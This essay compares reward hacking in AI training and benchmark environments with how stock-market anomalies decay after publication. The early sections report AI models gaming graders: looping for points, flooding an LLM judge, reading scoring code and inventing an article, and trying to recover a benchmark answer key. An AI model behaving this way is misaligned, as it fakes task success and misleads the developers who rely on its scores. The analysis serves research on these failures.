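# Do exploitable flaws in AI training and evaluation environments close or persist under optimisation pressure? A comparison with financial anomalies

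## Exploitable flaws, market anomalies and the question that links them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A developer gives the model a task, the model makes many attempts, and a grader scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that interviewed people in the field, says the grader is typically automatic, such as a software test or a second language model that marks the attempt against a rubric. The interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as a mark of a good task, because models find ways to game graders.

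An *environment* consists of a task, the workspace where the model attempts it, and the program that scores the attempt. The *verifier* is the part that determines whether an attempt earns reward. In mathematics it might compare the model's answer with a *reference solution*, the known correct answer; in programming it usually runs the model's code against tests. During training, the score is used to update the model. A benchmark has the same parts, but developers use it to test a model without changing it. Developers who choose between models or training recipes by their benchmark scores still select for whatever the verifier rewards. Training and benchmarking therefore both create *optimisation pressure*, meaning search or training directed at raising a score.

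The same environment can be used for both evaluation and training. *Gaia2* (2026) presents a benchmark for language-model agents and also tests the benchmark's verifier as a training reward. On search tasks where a correct attempt needs only one write action, the agent learned to fill that action with strings of increasingly complex code. The strings overwhelmed the language model judging the answers, which then passed attempts that should have failed. *Gaia2* reports no more cheating of this kind after a general check on style was added.

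### The boat race

The standard illustration, which predates today's language models by years, comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a computer game that most players understand as a boat race in which the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

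A *flaw* is a gap between what the verifier rewards and what the task's designer wanted. In this case, the verifier gave points for targets, but the designer wanted a finished race. An *exploit* is a particular way of earning reward through a flaw without doing the task, such as circling in that lagoon. *Specification gaming* means earning reward through exploits; many sources, including the US standards agency NIST, call it reward hacking. The distinction between flaw and exploit matters because a repair can block an exploit without removing the flaw. Removing the three targets from the lagoon would have blocked the exploit, but points would still have come from targets, and the agent might have scored just as well with another cluster. A *patch* is a change meant to block an exploit, whether or not it removes the flaw.

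DeepMind (2020) explained the same case through reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a goal because an agent learns more easily from them than from the final outcome alone. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best overall. They avoid this if they are potential-based, which means roughly that each move earns the change in some measure of position. Under that rule, a boat that returns to its starting point earns nothing overall from these rewards, whereas targets that keep reappearing let it earn more on every loop.

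Some flaws lie outside the scoring rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of this kind, distinguishes flawed rewards from workspaces with bugs or missing constraints, where an agent can bypass the challenge even though the reward is reasonable. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recalls a virtual body that used a simulator bug to scoot horizontally instead of learning to walk. In that case the designer has to fix the simulator rather than change what earns points, as in the boat race. The boundary is fuzzy in practice because the reward and the workspace define the task together.

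In language models, the behaviour can look more like office misconduct. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming when it scores highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's test settings, a model has to work through a set of task files and save its answers, but one file is empty. According to the prompt, a loose check will look for an answer to every task in the right basic format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, read the scoring code, and summarised an article that did not exist.

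### Anomalies, arbitrage and decay

Finance has a much older literature on exploitable errors. In standard theory, a higher average return on a share compensates investors for bearing more risk. An *anomaly* is a pattern in stock returns that standard models of risk do not explain and that a trader might profit from. *Arbitrage* is trading on a mispricing in a way that tends to remove it. Suppose the shares that fell most in December beat equally risky shares by 2% every January. A researcher publishes the pattern, traders buy those shares in late December, and their buying raises the price before January, which reduces the gain to 0.8%.

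The drop from 2% to 0.8% is *post-publication decay*, the fall in an anomaly's return after the study describing it appears. McLean and Pontiff (2016) estimated an average fall of 58% for anomalies in actual markets. This decay could come from trading or from overfitting, an alternative explanation that both they and *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) discuss. Overfitting happens when researchers search through many patterns and find some that look profitable only by luck, which does not last. Only the decay caused by trading is relevant to the comparison with AI.

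A market anomaly can close without anyone deciding to close it, because the purchases that earn the profit also push up the price. The profit shrinks as more money chases it. By contrast, an exploit in an AI environment earns the same reward on its thousandth use as on its first, and training may have made it more common by then. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models training against a fixed verifier, where the set of wrong answers that the verifier accepts stays the same and only how often the model produces them changes. The exploit goes away only if someone who maintains the environment notices and patches it.

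Heavy use of an environment may make its flaws easier to notice. Training exposed a weakness in Gaia2's verifier by pushing an agent to exploit it. So it is an empirical question whether heavier search for exploits leads to their removal, as trading does for mispricing, or to their wider use.

### Four quantities

Evidence on this question is easy to misread, because "reward hacking has fallen" can refer to any of four numbers.

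| Quantity | Meaning | In the boat race |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | How many gaps exist between what the verifier rewards and what the designer wanted | Points for targets, none for progress |
| Attack success rate | The share of deliberate attempts to exploit the environment that earn the reward | How often a player who sets out to score without racing succeeds |
| Unasked exploitation | How often a model exploits a flaw when nobody told it to | How often ordinary training ends in the lagoon |
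| Payoff | How much reward the exploit brings, compared with doing the task | About 20% more than human players scored |

The number of flaws is the hardest to count, and theory suggests that it is rarely zero. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats a pair of reward functions as hackable if some change in behaviour raises the expected score under one and lowers it under the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem, which applies when the set of possible behaviours includes every small variation on some behaviour. In that case, a reward function is unhackable only if it gives all behaviours the same score or ranks them exactly as the true goal does. If the set of behaviours is finite, an imperfect but unhackable reward function does exist under weak conditions. The theorem shows that a flaw exists, but not whether a given model will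 ever reach it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, come close to measuring all four quantities in one experiment. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model's verdict as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists of a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 families of these empty answers, the team recorded the share of 471 problems on which each judge accepted a typical example, which is also how often an attacker would succeed by submitting that string on purpose. They also recorded how often the model produced such answers on its own, which was 19 times in 174,760 responses. The exploits did not take hold within 300 training steps, so the team planted them in the model's earlier training data.

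Neither number alone was enough to predict which exploit would spread first. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model gives an answer by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. If a model gives a certain empty answer in 1% of attempts and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the answer earns reward in 0.6% of attempts. In all 12 of the main runs where an exploit spread, the exploit with the highest exposure spread first. It was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

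Whether an exploit spread also depended on how strongly training reinforced it. The training method scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, so an accepted exploit gets more reinforcement when honest attempts mostly fail. It got about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones, and exploits spread only on the hard problems. In those hard-problem runs, the model learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% overall accuracy in all three runs, but learned to exploit the 93.3% accurate model from which that judge was derived in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. The experiment used a small model with planted habits, so the rates probably do not carry over to commercial systems, but the results show that a judge can be more accurate overall and still easier to exploit.

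Flaws can also stay unchanged while models exploit them more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models in the same eight settings, with each pair made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. After that training, models exploited flaws without being asked 32% to 170% more often. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness to cheat, since the earlier models had more trouble getting far enough in the complicated settings to cheat.

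An attack success rate measures how often a model succeeds at cheating when told to, and models differ in how well this predicts their behaviour without such instructions. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, Qwen models became significantly better at exploits they had not been trained on only when the prompt asked them to cheat, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models improved whether or not it did. So repeated patching can lower the attack success rate and still leave it unclear how often a model will cheat without instructions.

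Attempts and successes also need separate counts, because counting only successes can miss most of the behaviour. Rogero cites an Anthropic analysis that documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key to BrowseComp, a benchmark with internet access.

Even a single measure can mislead when reported as a share. Moya and colleagues distinguish the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, from the overall probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of answers before training, half of them wrong, and 80% afterwards, a quarter of them wrong. The hacked share halves, even though accepted wrong answers double from 10% to 20% of all attempts.

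### Earlier comparisons with markets and rules

Several papers compare specification gaming with economic behaviour, mostly in passing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions markets in one clause, which lists arbitrage in financial markets alongside speedrunning in video games and mimicry in evolution as cases where a poor approximation becomes a liability. A finance paper, *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (2025), takes the comparison further. It considers an agent that learns to trade in a simulated market and splits the agent's profit into a part consistent with the laws of pricing and a part that comes from the simulator's errors, which it calls ghost arbitrage. The paper assumes that simple hedging strategies already capture nearly all of the lawful profit, which would make any substantial further gain ghost arbitrage.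 Ghost arbitrage lacks the price correction that arbitrage can bring in a real market, because profit inside a simulator gives no real trader a reason to move a price.

Exploitable flaws in AI environments may resemble regulatory loopholes more than market anomalies. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) connects reward hacking with capital-requirement arbitrage, in which banks rearrange their holdings to satisfy the rules on paper without a matching reduction in risk. Using such a loophole does not close it, so the regulator has to rewrite the rule, much as a maintainer has to patch a verifier.

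Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, draw on the economics of employment, where a worker with several duties neglects those the employer does not measure. They prove from five axioms, including that evaluation is finite, that an optimised AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug. On that view, a patch moves the neglect elsewhere. The proof does not show how serious the remaining neglect will be or how quickly patches can reduce it.

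The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that developers who find and fix leaks by hand will eventually lose, because they are relying on human effort against optimisation pressure that grows exponentially. It proposes something like a legal system, with appeals against impossible tasks, random audits, and verifiers that keep an archive of past exploits. The author calls the proposal speculative, and the prediction about fixing leaks by hand rests on trends, without measurements of how quickly repaired environments fail. No published study appears to have directly tested whether flaws in AI environments close under optimisation pressure the way market anomalies shrink under trading.

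## How far stock-market anomalies shrink after publication

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, by McLean and Pontiff, is the standard measurement of post-publication decay. It covers 97 predictors from 80 studies. A predictor is a characteristic of a company or its shares, such as recent price gains, that is associated with higher or lower returns later. For most predictors, McLean and Pontiff ranked stocks by the characteristic, then calculated the return from buying the fifth expected to do best, based on the original study, and selling short the fifth expected to do worst. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. The return on this long-short portfolio is the difference between the two groups' returns. Later studies measure anomalies in much the same way, with different cut-offs.

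### Three periods in the life of an anomaly

McLean and Pontiff split each predictor's history at the end of the original study's data and again at the study's publication.

| Period | Average length | Average return per month | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication (to 2013) | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

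The simple averages in the table fall by 31% and 55%. The 26% and 58% declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier return, so that a change in the mix of predictors is not mistaken for decay. McLean and Pontiff could reject both the hypothesis that returns vanish after publication and the hypothesis that they stay the same.

The months between the end of the sample and publication help separate the effects of overfitting and trading. A return that came only from luck in the sample should disappear as soon as the sample ends. Traders who learn about a predictor from a journal can't act on it until it is published. The 26% fall before publication therefore estimates statistical bias, which includes overfitting and any other way that researchers' choice and reporting of results inflates the published return.

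The 26-point estimate of bias is an upper bound because some traders learn of a finding before its journal publication. On average, a study appeared on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, a year earlier. Trades based on the working paper would lower the return before publication, and the method would count that drop as bias. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 points (58 minus 26) to trading informed by publication, and treat that figure as a lower bound.

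The lower bound holds only if nothing else was reducing returns over the same years. When McLean and Pontiff removed the effects shared by all the predictors in each month, the falls became 31% and 53%. The decline after publication is still large, but the gap between the two figures shrinks from 32 points to about 22.

They also found signs that investors were trading on the published predictors. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks that the portfolios held. Short sellers increased their bets against the stocks that an investor using a predictor would sell, relative to those the investor would buy. The returns of newly published predictors began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, which would happen if the same investors traded on all of them.

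### What happens to 100 units of published return

Suppose an anomaly earned 100 units in the original study. By McLean and Pontiff's estimates, up to 26 of those units may never have been real. Trading removes 32 of the other 74, or 43%, leaving 42.

The 43% depends heavily on the estimate of bias. *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) cites work by Chen and Zimmermann that puts the bias in US anomaly returns at 12%. At the other extreme, it cites Linnainmaa and Roberts, who studied 36 accounting-based anomalies and found that returns were about 60% lower both before and after the original sample periods. Trading on a study cannot reduce returns from before its sample began, so Linnainmaa and Roberts attributed the lower returns to data mining, which often leads to overfitting. The table applies different amounts of bias to the same 58% fall.

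| Units that were never real | Real units at the start | Units removed by trading | Share of the real return removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 12 | 88 | 46 | 52% |
| 26 | 74 | 32 | 43% |
| 58 | 42 | 0 | 0% |

In every row the published return falls from 100 to 42. Depending on the bias, trading closed more than half of the real mispricing or none of it. The estimates come from different sets of anomalies, so the table only illustrates how much the answer can vary.

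### Testing for luck

Comparing published predictors with patterns that nobody published helps show how much publication matters. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, built about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory. For each published predictor, they selected the ratios that looked statistically significant in the same years, and scaled all returns to average 100 in that original sample period. After that period, returns averaged 53 for the published predictors and 51 for the mined ratios.

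If publication were the main cause of decay, the published predictors should have fallen further than the mined ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because data mining found many of the same themes as the journals, such as investment, share issues and accruals (the part of reported earnings not yet received as cash). Traders acting on a published predictor would also have moved the prices of stocks selected by a similar mined ratio.

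In the same study, Chen and colleagues formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols to see what luck alone would produce. They selected the portfolios that looked significant in the original years, and the average return of these afterwards was about zero. The mined accounting ratios kept half of their average return, so they can't have been mostly noise.

Some of the accounting patterns also lasted too long to be flukes. Chen and colleagues tracked the 20 groups of ratios that were strongest from 1963 to 1980. Their average returns did not decline between 1981 and 2004, but then fell to about 40% of their pre-1981 level. Returns due to luck should have disappeared in 1981, so the later drop looks much more like real closure.

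Foreign markets offer another test of how much of the published returns came from luck, since luck in American data should not produce returns elsewhere. Jacobs and Müller studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. In the years after the original samples ended, the anomalies earned about two-thirds of their original American returns outside the United States. That suggests luck accounts for at most about a third of the average published return, and perhaps less, since researchers had looked mainly for patterns that work in America.

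Of the 39 markets studied, only the United States had a reliable decline in anomaly returns after publication. Returns there fell by 38% after the sample period and 62% after publication with all stocks weighted equally, and by 37% and 66% with larger companies weighted more heavily. Investors everywhere could read the same journals, so knowledge of an anomaly was not enough to close it. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to arbitrage separate national markets. When they looked only at large stocks, or at anomalies that had been similarly strong in the United States and abroad, a decline sometimes appeared in the major foreign markets too.

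They conclude that both falls in the American data, including the one before publication, are mostly due to arbitrage. If so, the 26 units in the worked example were largely real, and early traders had already begun to remove them.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Across the 60 strategies it covers, the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much the return fluctuates, fell by 43% on average after publication. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in this fall between strategies. For each year later that a strategy was published, the fall was about 5 percentage points larger.

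That trend fits either explanation. Later researchers may have had to search harder for something new, which produces more flukes, or traders may have become quicker to act on what they read. Signs of overfitting, such as complicated formulas and results that depended on a few observations, explained another 15% of the variation. Strategies that used larger, more liquid stocks did decay more, but measures of how easy a strategy was to trade added almost nothing once the paper took the other variables into account. These measures describe how easily money could have moved into a strategy, not how much did, so the result is weaker evidence against arbitrage than it first appears.

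### The case that most anomalies are real

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, dispute the idea that published anomalies are mostly flukes. They tested 119 American anomalies that the original studies had reported as significant, and 98 of them (82.4%) were still significant. Hou, Xue and Zhang had earlier put the rate at 35%. Much of the difference arises because Hou and colleagues used raw returns, whereas Jensen and colleagues used *alpha*, the part of the return that exposure to the overall market does not explain. A larger data set covering 153 anomalies and 93 countries also gave a rate of 82.4%.

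They also argue that returns should look smaller after publication even if the anomaly is real and nobody trades on it. Before seeing any data, a cautious reader expects a new anomaly to earn nothing. If a study then reports 10% a year, the reader's best guess should lie between zero and 10%. If the starting expectation and the new data deserve equal weight, the best guess is 5%, and a later fall by half would be no surprise.

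So the 26 units that were never real need not have come from anomalies that were complete flukes, because a real anomaly can also have an exaggerated published return. Jensen and colleagues found that the actual decline was somewhat larger than their model predicts, and they allow that arbitrage or data mining could explain the difference.

The anomalies' high replication rate is better evidence that they once existed than that they still make money, because the main American test uses each anomaly's whole history, including the years before publication. An anomaly that earned steady returns for 40 years and nothing for the last ten could still pass. If the anomalies did once exist, more of their later decline must be due to closure.

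### Publication or the calendar

Journals published many anomalies in the same decades that trading became much cheaper and faster. These anomalies might therefore have shrunk at about the same time even without publication.

Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong (2014), in *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity*, compared 12 well-known anomalies before and after January 2001, when the New York Stock Exchange began to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. The change narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, and the average return on a strategy that combined the anomalies roughly halved afterwards. Profits also tended to be lower when hedge funds managed more money, when short selling was heavier and when shares changed hands more often. Between 1950 and 1975, when trading volume was low, the anomalies did not weaken. These results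 suggest that trading weakened the anomalies, but they don't link the decline to publication in particular.

In *What Drives Anomaly Decay?*, Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared the two explanations and found that anomalies faded mainly around jumps in market liquidity (the ease of trading shares without moving their price). Publication explained a smaller part of the decay. A later draft covers 204 anomalies and links 61% of the decay to increases in liquidity, according to LeCompte's summary in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*.

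Auer and Rottmann (2019), in *Have capital market anomalies worldwide attenuated in the recent era*, revisited the work of Chordia and colleagues with four anomalies in 21 developed markets, but found no robust decline in the United States or in most of the other countries, according to the conclusion quoted in Quantpedia's *Does High Market Liquidity Cause Vanishing Equity Anomaly Returns?* Four anomalies are a small sample, and two of them, momentum and value, are among the most famous in finance, so they may not be typical.

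Regressions by Chen and colleagues show that the choice of control can greatly change the estimated loss. With returns scaled to 100, predictors lost about 42 points after their original samples ended. When the regressions allowed for a general drop in returns after 2004, that drop was about 60 points, and the separate loss at the end of the sample disappeared for most predictors. Predictors that the original studies had explained as a reward for risk still seemed to lose about 23 points, but that estimate was imprecise. The result for most predictors fits poorly with McLean and Pontiff, whose publication effect remained after their own controls for time. It is also too uncertain to settle the matter, since its margin of error includes a loss of more than 25 points at the end of the sample.

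### The most recent returns

Studies with more data from after 2005 find larger declines. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023) examines 204 anomalies, which earned an average of 68 basis points (0.68%) a month before trading costs in their original samples. Returns fell by about 50% after publication, much as McLean and Pontiff had found. In the months after 2005 alone, the decline was 72%. After trading costs, it was 93%, and the average anomaly earned 4 basis points a month.

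The 93% is the fall in what a trader keeps after costs, so it overstates how much of the mispricing has closed. A return that drops from 68 to 19 basis points before costs has fallen by 72%. If trading costs take 15 basis points from both figures, the return drops from 53 to 4, a fall of 92%, although prices have changed by the same amount. The 72% is more useful for the comparison with AI.

The newest measurement, Chen and Welch's *What Useful Alphas?* (2026), splits the histories of about 200 anomalies at the end of 2005. It also repeats the analysis using only the largest companies, roughly 3,000 of them.

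| Median return per month | Through 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 48 basis points | 19 basis points |
| Larger stocks only | 26 basis points | 7 basis points |

Chen and Welch emphasise the drop from 48 to 7, about 85%. Only part of that drop is decay over time, because the comparison also moves from all stocks to larger ones, where anomalies had always been weaker. The median return fell by about 60% across all stocks and 73% among the larger ones. These figures combine the effects of publication and cheaper trading, because the data are split at a calendar date rather than at each anomaly's publication date.

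Chen and Welch also asked whether any individual anomalies had survived. Even if every true return were zero, some of 170 anomalies would do well by chance. Among the larger stocks after 2005, the spread of returns was almost exactly what chance would produce. The best anomaly earned 66 basis points a month, but adjusting for luck cut the estimate to 6 basis points, or to 13 under a different assumption about the average anomaly.

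They conclude that the anomalies were real and that investors have largely traded them away. The lack of returns since 2006 cannot show that the anomalies were real, because flukes would have disappeared too. They rely on earlier research for that claim, and the accounting patterns that kept their full strength from 1981 to 2004 give it some support.

### How quickly returns fall

In McLean and Pontiff's year-by-year estimates, anomaly returns decline unevenly. In the first year after the original sample ended, monthly returns were as high as before. They then dropped more than 20 basis points below that level and stayed there until two years after publication. The shortfall was 41 basis points in the third year after publication, 43 in the fourth and 21 in the fifth, and it averaged 34 after that. Splitting the data this finely makes each estimate less reliable, so the fifth-year rebound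 may be noise.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that average profits began to weaken about 18 months before publication, when drafts were probably circulating. They then fell so fast that, according to the paper, arbitrage is unlikely to be the cause. In McLean and Pontiff's figures, much of the decline came later, which gives traders more time to read a study and act on it.

Evidence from China suggests that trading signals can fade within a few years. *AlphaAgent* (2025) tracked several widely used signals on the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares. Their correlations with later returns started between 0.022 and 0.036 and fell to nearly zero over five years. The paper attributes this largely to crowding, meaning that too many investors were using the same signals, but says overfitting may explain one case. Signals from the paper's own method held steady, but that method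 has not yet had the years of public use that the older signals had.

The rate at which returns decay is not enough alone to identify the cause. An earlier version of *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) fitted a curve to falling returns and treated departures from the curve as a sign of crowding. The revised version withdraws that interpretation because returns can fall for other reasons.

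### Whether investors could earn what remains

In the worked example, 42 of the 100 units survive publication. If that profit is real, it is odd that traders leave it. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025) argue in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication* that an investor who read about a new anomaly could not have captured much of the profit.

Their argument is about how much to invest in an anomaly. Alpha reflects the improvement an investor can get by adding the anomaly to a holding of the whole market, but the investor gets the full improvement only by putting the right share of the portfolio into it. The usual calculation finds that share afterwards, using the same returns it is measuring. A real investor has to choose the share in advance, and the wrong choice gives up some of the gain or can even leave the portfolio worse than the market alone.

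Gonçalves and colleagues tested 177 anomalies with data running to 2023. Under the usual calculation, the average alpha fell after publication but stayed clearly positive. When they set the share using only data from before publication, the average alpha after publication was close to zero and not statistically significant. Allowing for the expected decay in advance made little difference.

The anomalies have not closed, since the price pattern still appears in the usual measurement, but investors may have little reason to trade on any one of them. Investors who combine many anomalies can do better, though in the paper's model even they trade too cautiously to remove the remaining returns.

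### False discoveries and real closure

Measured returns fall after publication partly because some anomalies were false discoveries and partly because real ones close. Evidence from foreign markets and long-lived accounting patterns makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole decline in the United States. But it remains uncertain how much of the decline is real, and how much of that is due to publication rather than cheaper trading.

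Counts of flaws in AI environments can mislead in the same way. Suppose a reviewer reports exploits in 100 tasks, the maintainers patch the environment, and a second review finds exploits in 42. If 26 of the original reports were mistakes that the second review did not repeat, the patches fixed only 32 of the 74 tasks that had real exploits, even though the count fell by 58. Maintainers can check for such mistakes by running each reported exploit on the unpatched environment. Finance researchers have no equivalent test, because they cannot rerun the original years to see whether the return appears again.

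## Why capital closes some anomalies and leaves others

In the worked example, 42 of the 74 real units of return remained after publication, according to McLean and Pontiff's estimates, even though traders could read about them. The explanation starts with what a purchase does to a price.

### How buying removes the profit

Suppose a share sells for $90 today but will be worth $100 in a year. A trader who knows this starts buying. She takes the cheapest offers first, then has to pay more for the next ones. Say her purchases lift the price to $93. A second trader with the same information can now gain $7 a share instead of $10, and his purchases lift the price to $95, which leaves $5 for a third. Each trader's buying reduces the profit left for the next. Short sellers push down the price of an overpriced share in the same way.

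A simple model describes the process:

a(K) = a0 − λK

An anomaly returns a0 before anyone trades on it, and each unit of capital that trades on it lowers the return by λ (lambda), the price impact. With K units of capital, the remaining return is a(K) = a0 − λK. Traders need a minimum return, c, to cover their research, trading costs and risk. New capital enters while a(K) is above c and stops when the two are equal, at K = (a0 − c)/λ.

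Take a0 = 74 and c = 42, and suppose that each $1 million of capital lowers the return by one unit.

| Capital (K) | Return left | Return minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 74 | 32 |
| $10 million | 64 | 22 |
| $20 million | 54 | 12 |
| $32 million | 42 | 0 |
| $40 million | 34 | −8 |

Capital stops entering at $32 million, leaving a mispricing of 42, equal to the cost c. If price impact were twice as strong, $16 million would be enough to reach the same level. If instead the cost fell to 20, another $22 million would enter and the mispricing would fall to 20. An anomaly that starts below c attracts no capital and persists in full.

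The value of 42 for c comes only from fitting the model to the average decay, and nobody has measured costs at that level. But Chen and Velikov found a near-zero return after trading costs in the years since 2005, as one would expect if traders enter until little profit is left.

The number of traders also affects how much of an anomaly remains. A trader who alone knew of it would stop early, because each purchase would raise the price of her later ones. Her total profit is K × (32 − K), which is greatest at $16 million, where 58 units of return remain. Publication brings in competitors, who keep buying until only 42 units remain, so it can shrink an anomaly even if trading gets no cheaper.

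For an exploit in an AI environment with a fixed verifier, λ is zero.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Part of c is the cost of finding the mispricing. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that this cost alone keeps prices from becoming fully accurate. If prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did any research, prices would reflect none of its findings, and a trader could profit by paying a modest amount for it, so neither situation can last.

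Grossman and Stiglitz model a market with an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know. A risky asset's return has one part that traders can learn by paying a fee and another part that nobody can foresee. Traders who pay the fee buy when they learn good news, which raises the price, so those who haven't paid can treat a high price as a sign of good news. The sign is unreliable because the amount of the asset for sale varies, and a shortage also raises the price. As more traders pay, the price follows the news more closely and the advantage of having paid shrinks. Traders stop paying once the informed do no better, after the fee, than the uninformed.

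For one standard description of risk and returns, they calculated how much stays hidden. When some traders pay the fee and others don't, the share of the variation in the news that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2rc) − 1) / n

where r measures the traders' aversion to risk, c is the fee, and n is the variance of the part they can learn divided by the variance of the part they can't. If rc is 0.05 and n is 0.5, the price hides about 21% of the variation. Halving the fee reduces that to about 10%. Random swings in supply do not appear in the formula. Larger swings make it more profitable to have the news, and this attracts just enough extra informed traders to cancel their effect on the price.

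Once an anomaly is published, anyone can read about it in a journal. The cost of obtaining information therefore explains mispricing before publication better than it explains why so much remains afterwards. The costs of acting on the information matter more for the mispricing that remains.

### Trading with other people's money

A trader may have to abandon a good position before it pays off. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, give the example of two contracts on the same German government bonds, one selling for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt makes 5,000 marks when the prices meet. The two exchanges require deposits of 6,500 marks in total. If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 marks immediately. The gap has doubled, so the trade is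 more attractive, but a trader who can't raise the cash has to close it at a loss.

Most arbitrageurs also manage money for outside investors, who know little about the strategy. When the fund loses money, these investors can't tell bad luck from a bad manager. It is reasonable for them to withdraw some of their money, even though the expected return on the trade has risen.

In Shleifer and Vishny's example, an asset is worth 1, but its price is certain to reach that value only in the third of three periods. Without arbitrageurs, pessimistic investors would push the price down to 0.70 in the first period. The arbitrageurs spend all their funds, 0.20, on the asset and raise the price to 0.90.

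Suppose the pessimism deepens in the second period, so that the price would be 0.60 without the arbitrageurs. If they still had 0.20 to invest, they could keep the price at 0.80. But they have lost money as the price fell, and their clients withdraw a little of what is left, so their funds shrink to about 0.16 and the price drops to 0.76. A buyer at that price would earn 31% by the third period, compared with 11% for a buyer at 0.90. Yet the arbitrageurs sell, reducing their holding from 0.222 units of the asset to 0.214.

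Most of the extra fall comes from the trading losses. If the clients had withdrawn nothing, the price would have been 0.77 instead of 0.76. The prospect of such losses also makes arbitrageurs more cautious at the start. If there is a 50% chance that the pessimism deepens, they keep some cash in reserve, and the price in the first period is 0.87 instead of 0.90.

Some funds restrict withdrawals, and traders with fresh money could step in when prices fall too far. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that the two together would be enough in an extreme episode. Investors dislike locking up their money with a manager who may turn out to be bad, and outsiders rarely know a specialised market well enough to enter it quickly.

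### Evidence that costs matter

If costs determine how much of an anomaly's return remains, anomalies in shares that are expensive or risky to trade should keep higher returns. McLean and Pontiff tested this with five measures of cost and an index that combines them. All six had the expected relationship with returns after publication, and four were statistically significant at the 5% level. One of the strongest results was for idiosyncratic risk, the part of a share's price movement that the market and the share's industry do not explain. Portfolios whose shares ranked ten percentiles higher on this risk had monthly returns after publication that were about 0.20 percentage points higher.

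McLean and Pontiff also expected costly anomalies to fall by less after publication, but the evidence for that is weak. The difference was significant on only one of their six measures of cost, the dollar value of trading. On most measures, the costly anomalies had earned more before publication too, and then fell about as far as the cheap ones. This is less of a problem for the model than it seems, because the size of the fall depends on where the return started. A return that drops from 90 to 60 falls as far as one that drops from 50 to 20, but it remains higher.

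It is harder to rule out that small and volatile shares earn higher returns simply as a reward for risk. Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, avoided this problem by studying a pilot scheme that made an almost random selection of shares easier to sell short.

At the time, the New York Stock Exchange had an uptick rule, which let short sellers sell only at a price above the last different price. This made it hard to sell short while a share was falling. For the pilot, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ranked the stocks in the Russell 3000 index by trading volume on each exchange and chose every third one. From May 2005 to July 2007, short sellers could ignore the rule in those stocks. Chu and colleagues compared the long-short returns of 11 well-known anomalies among 515 pilot stocks with those among 1,025 others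 on the New York and American exchanges.

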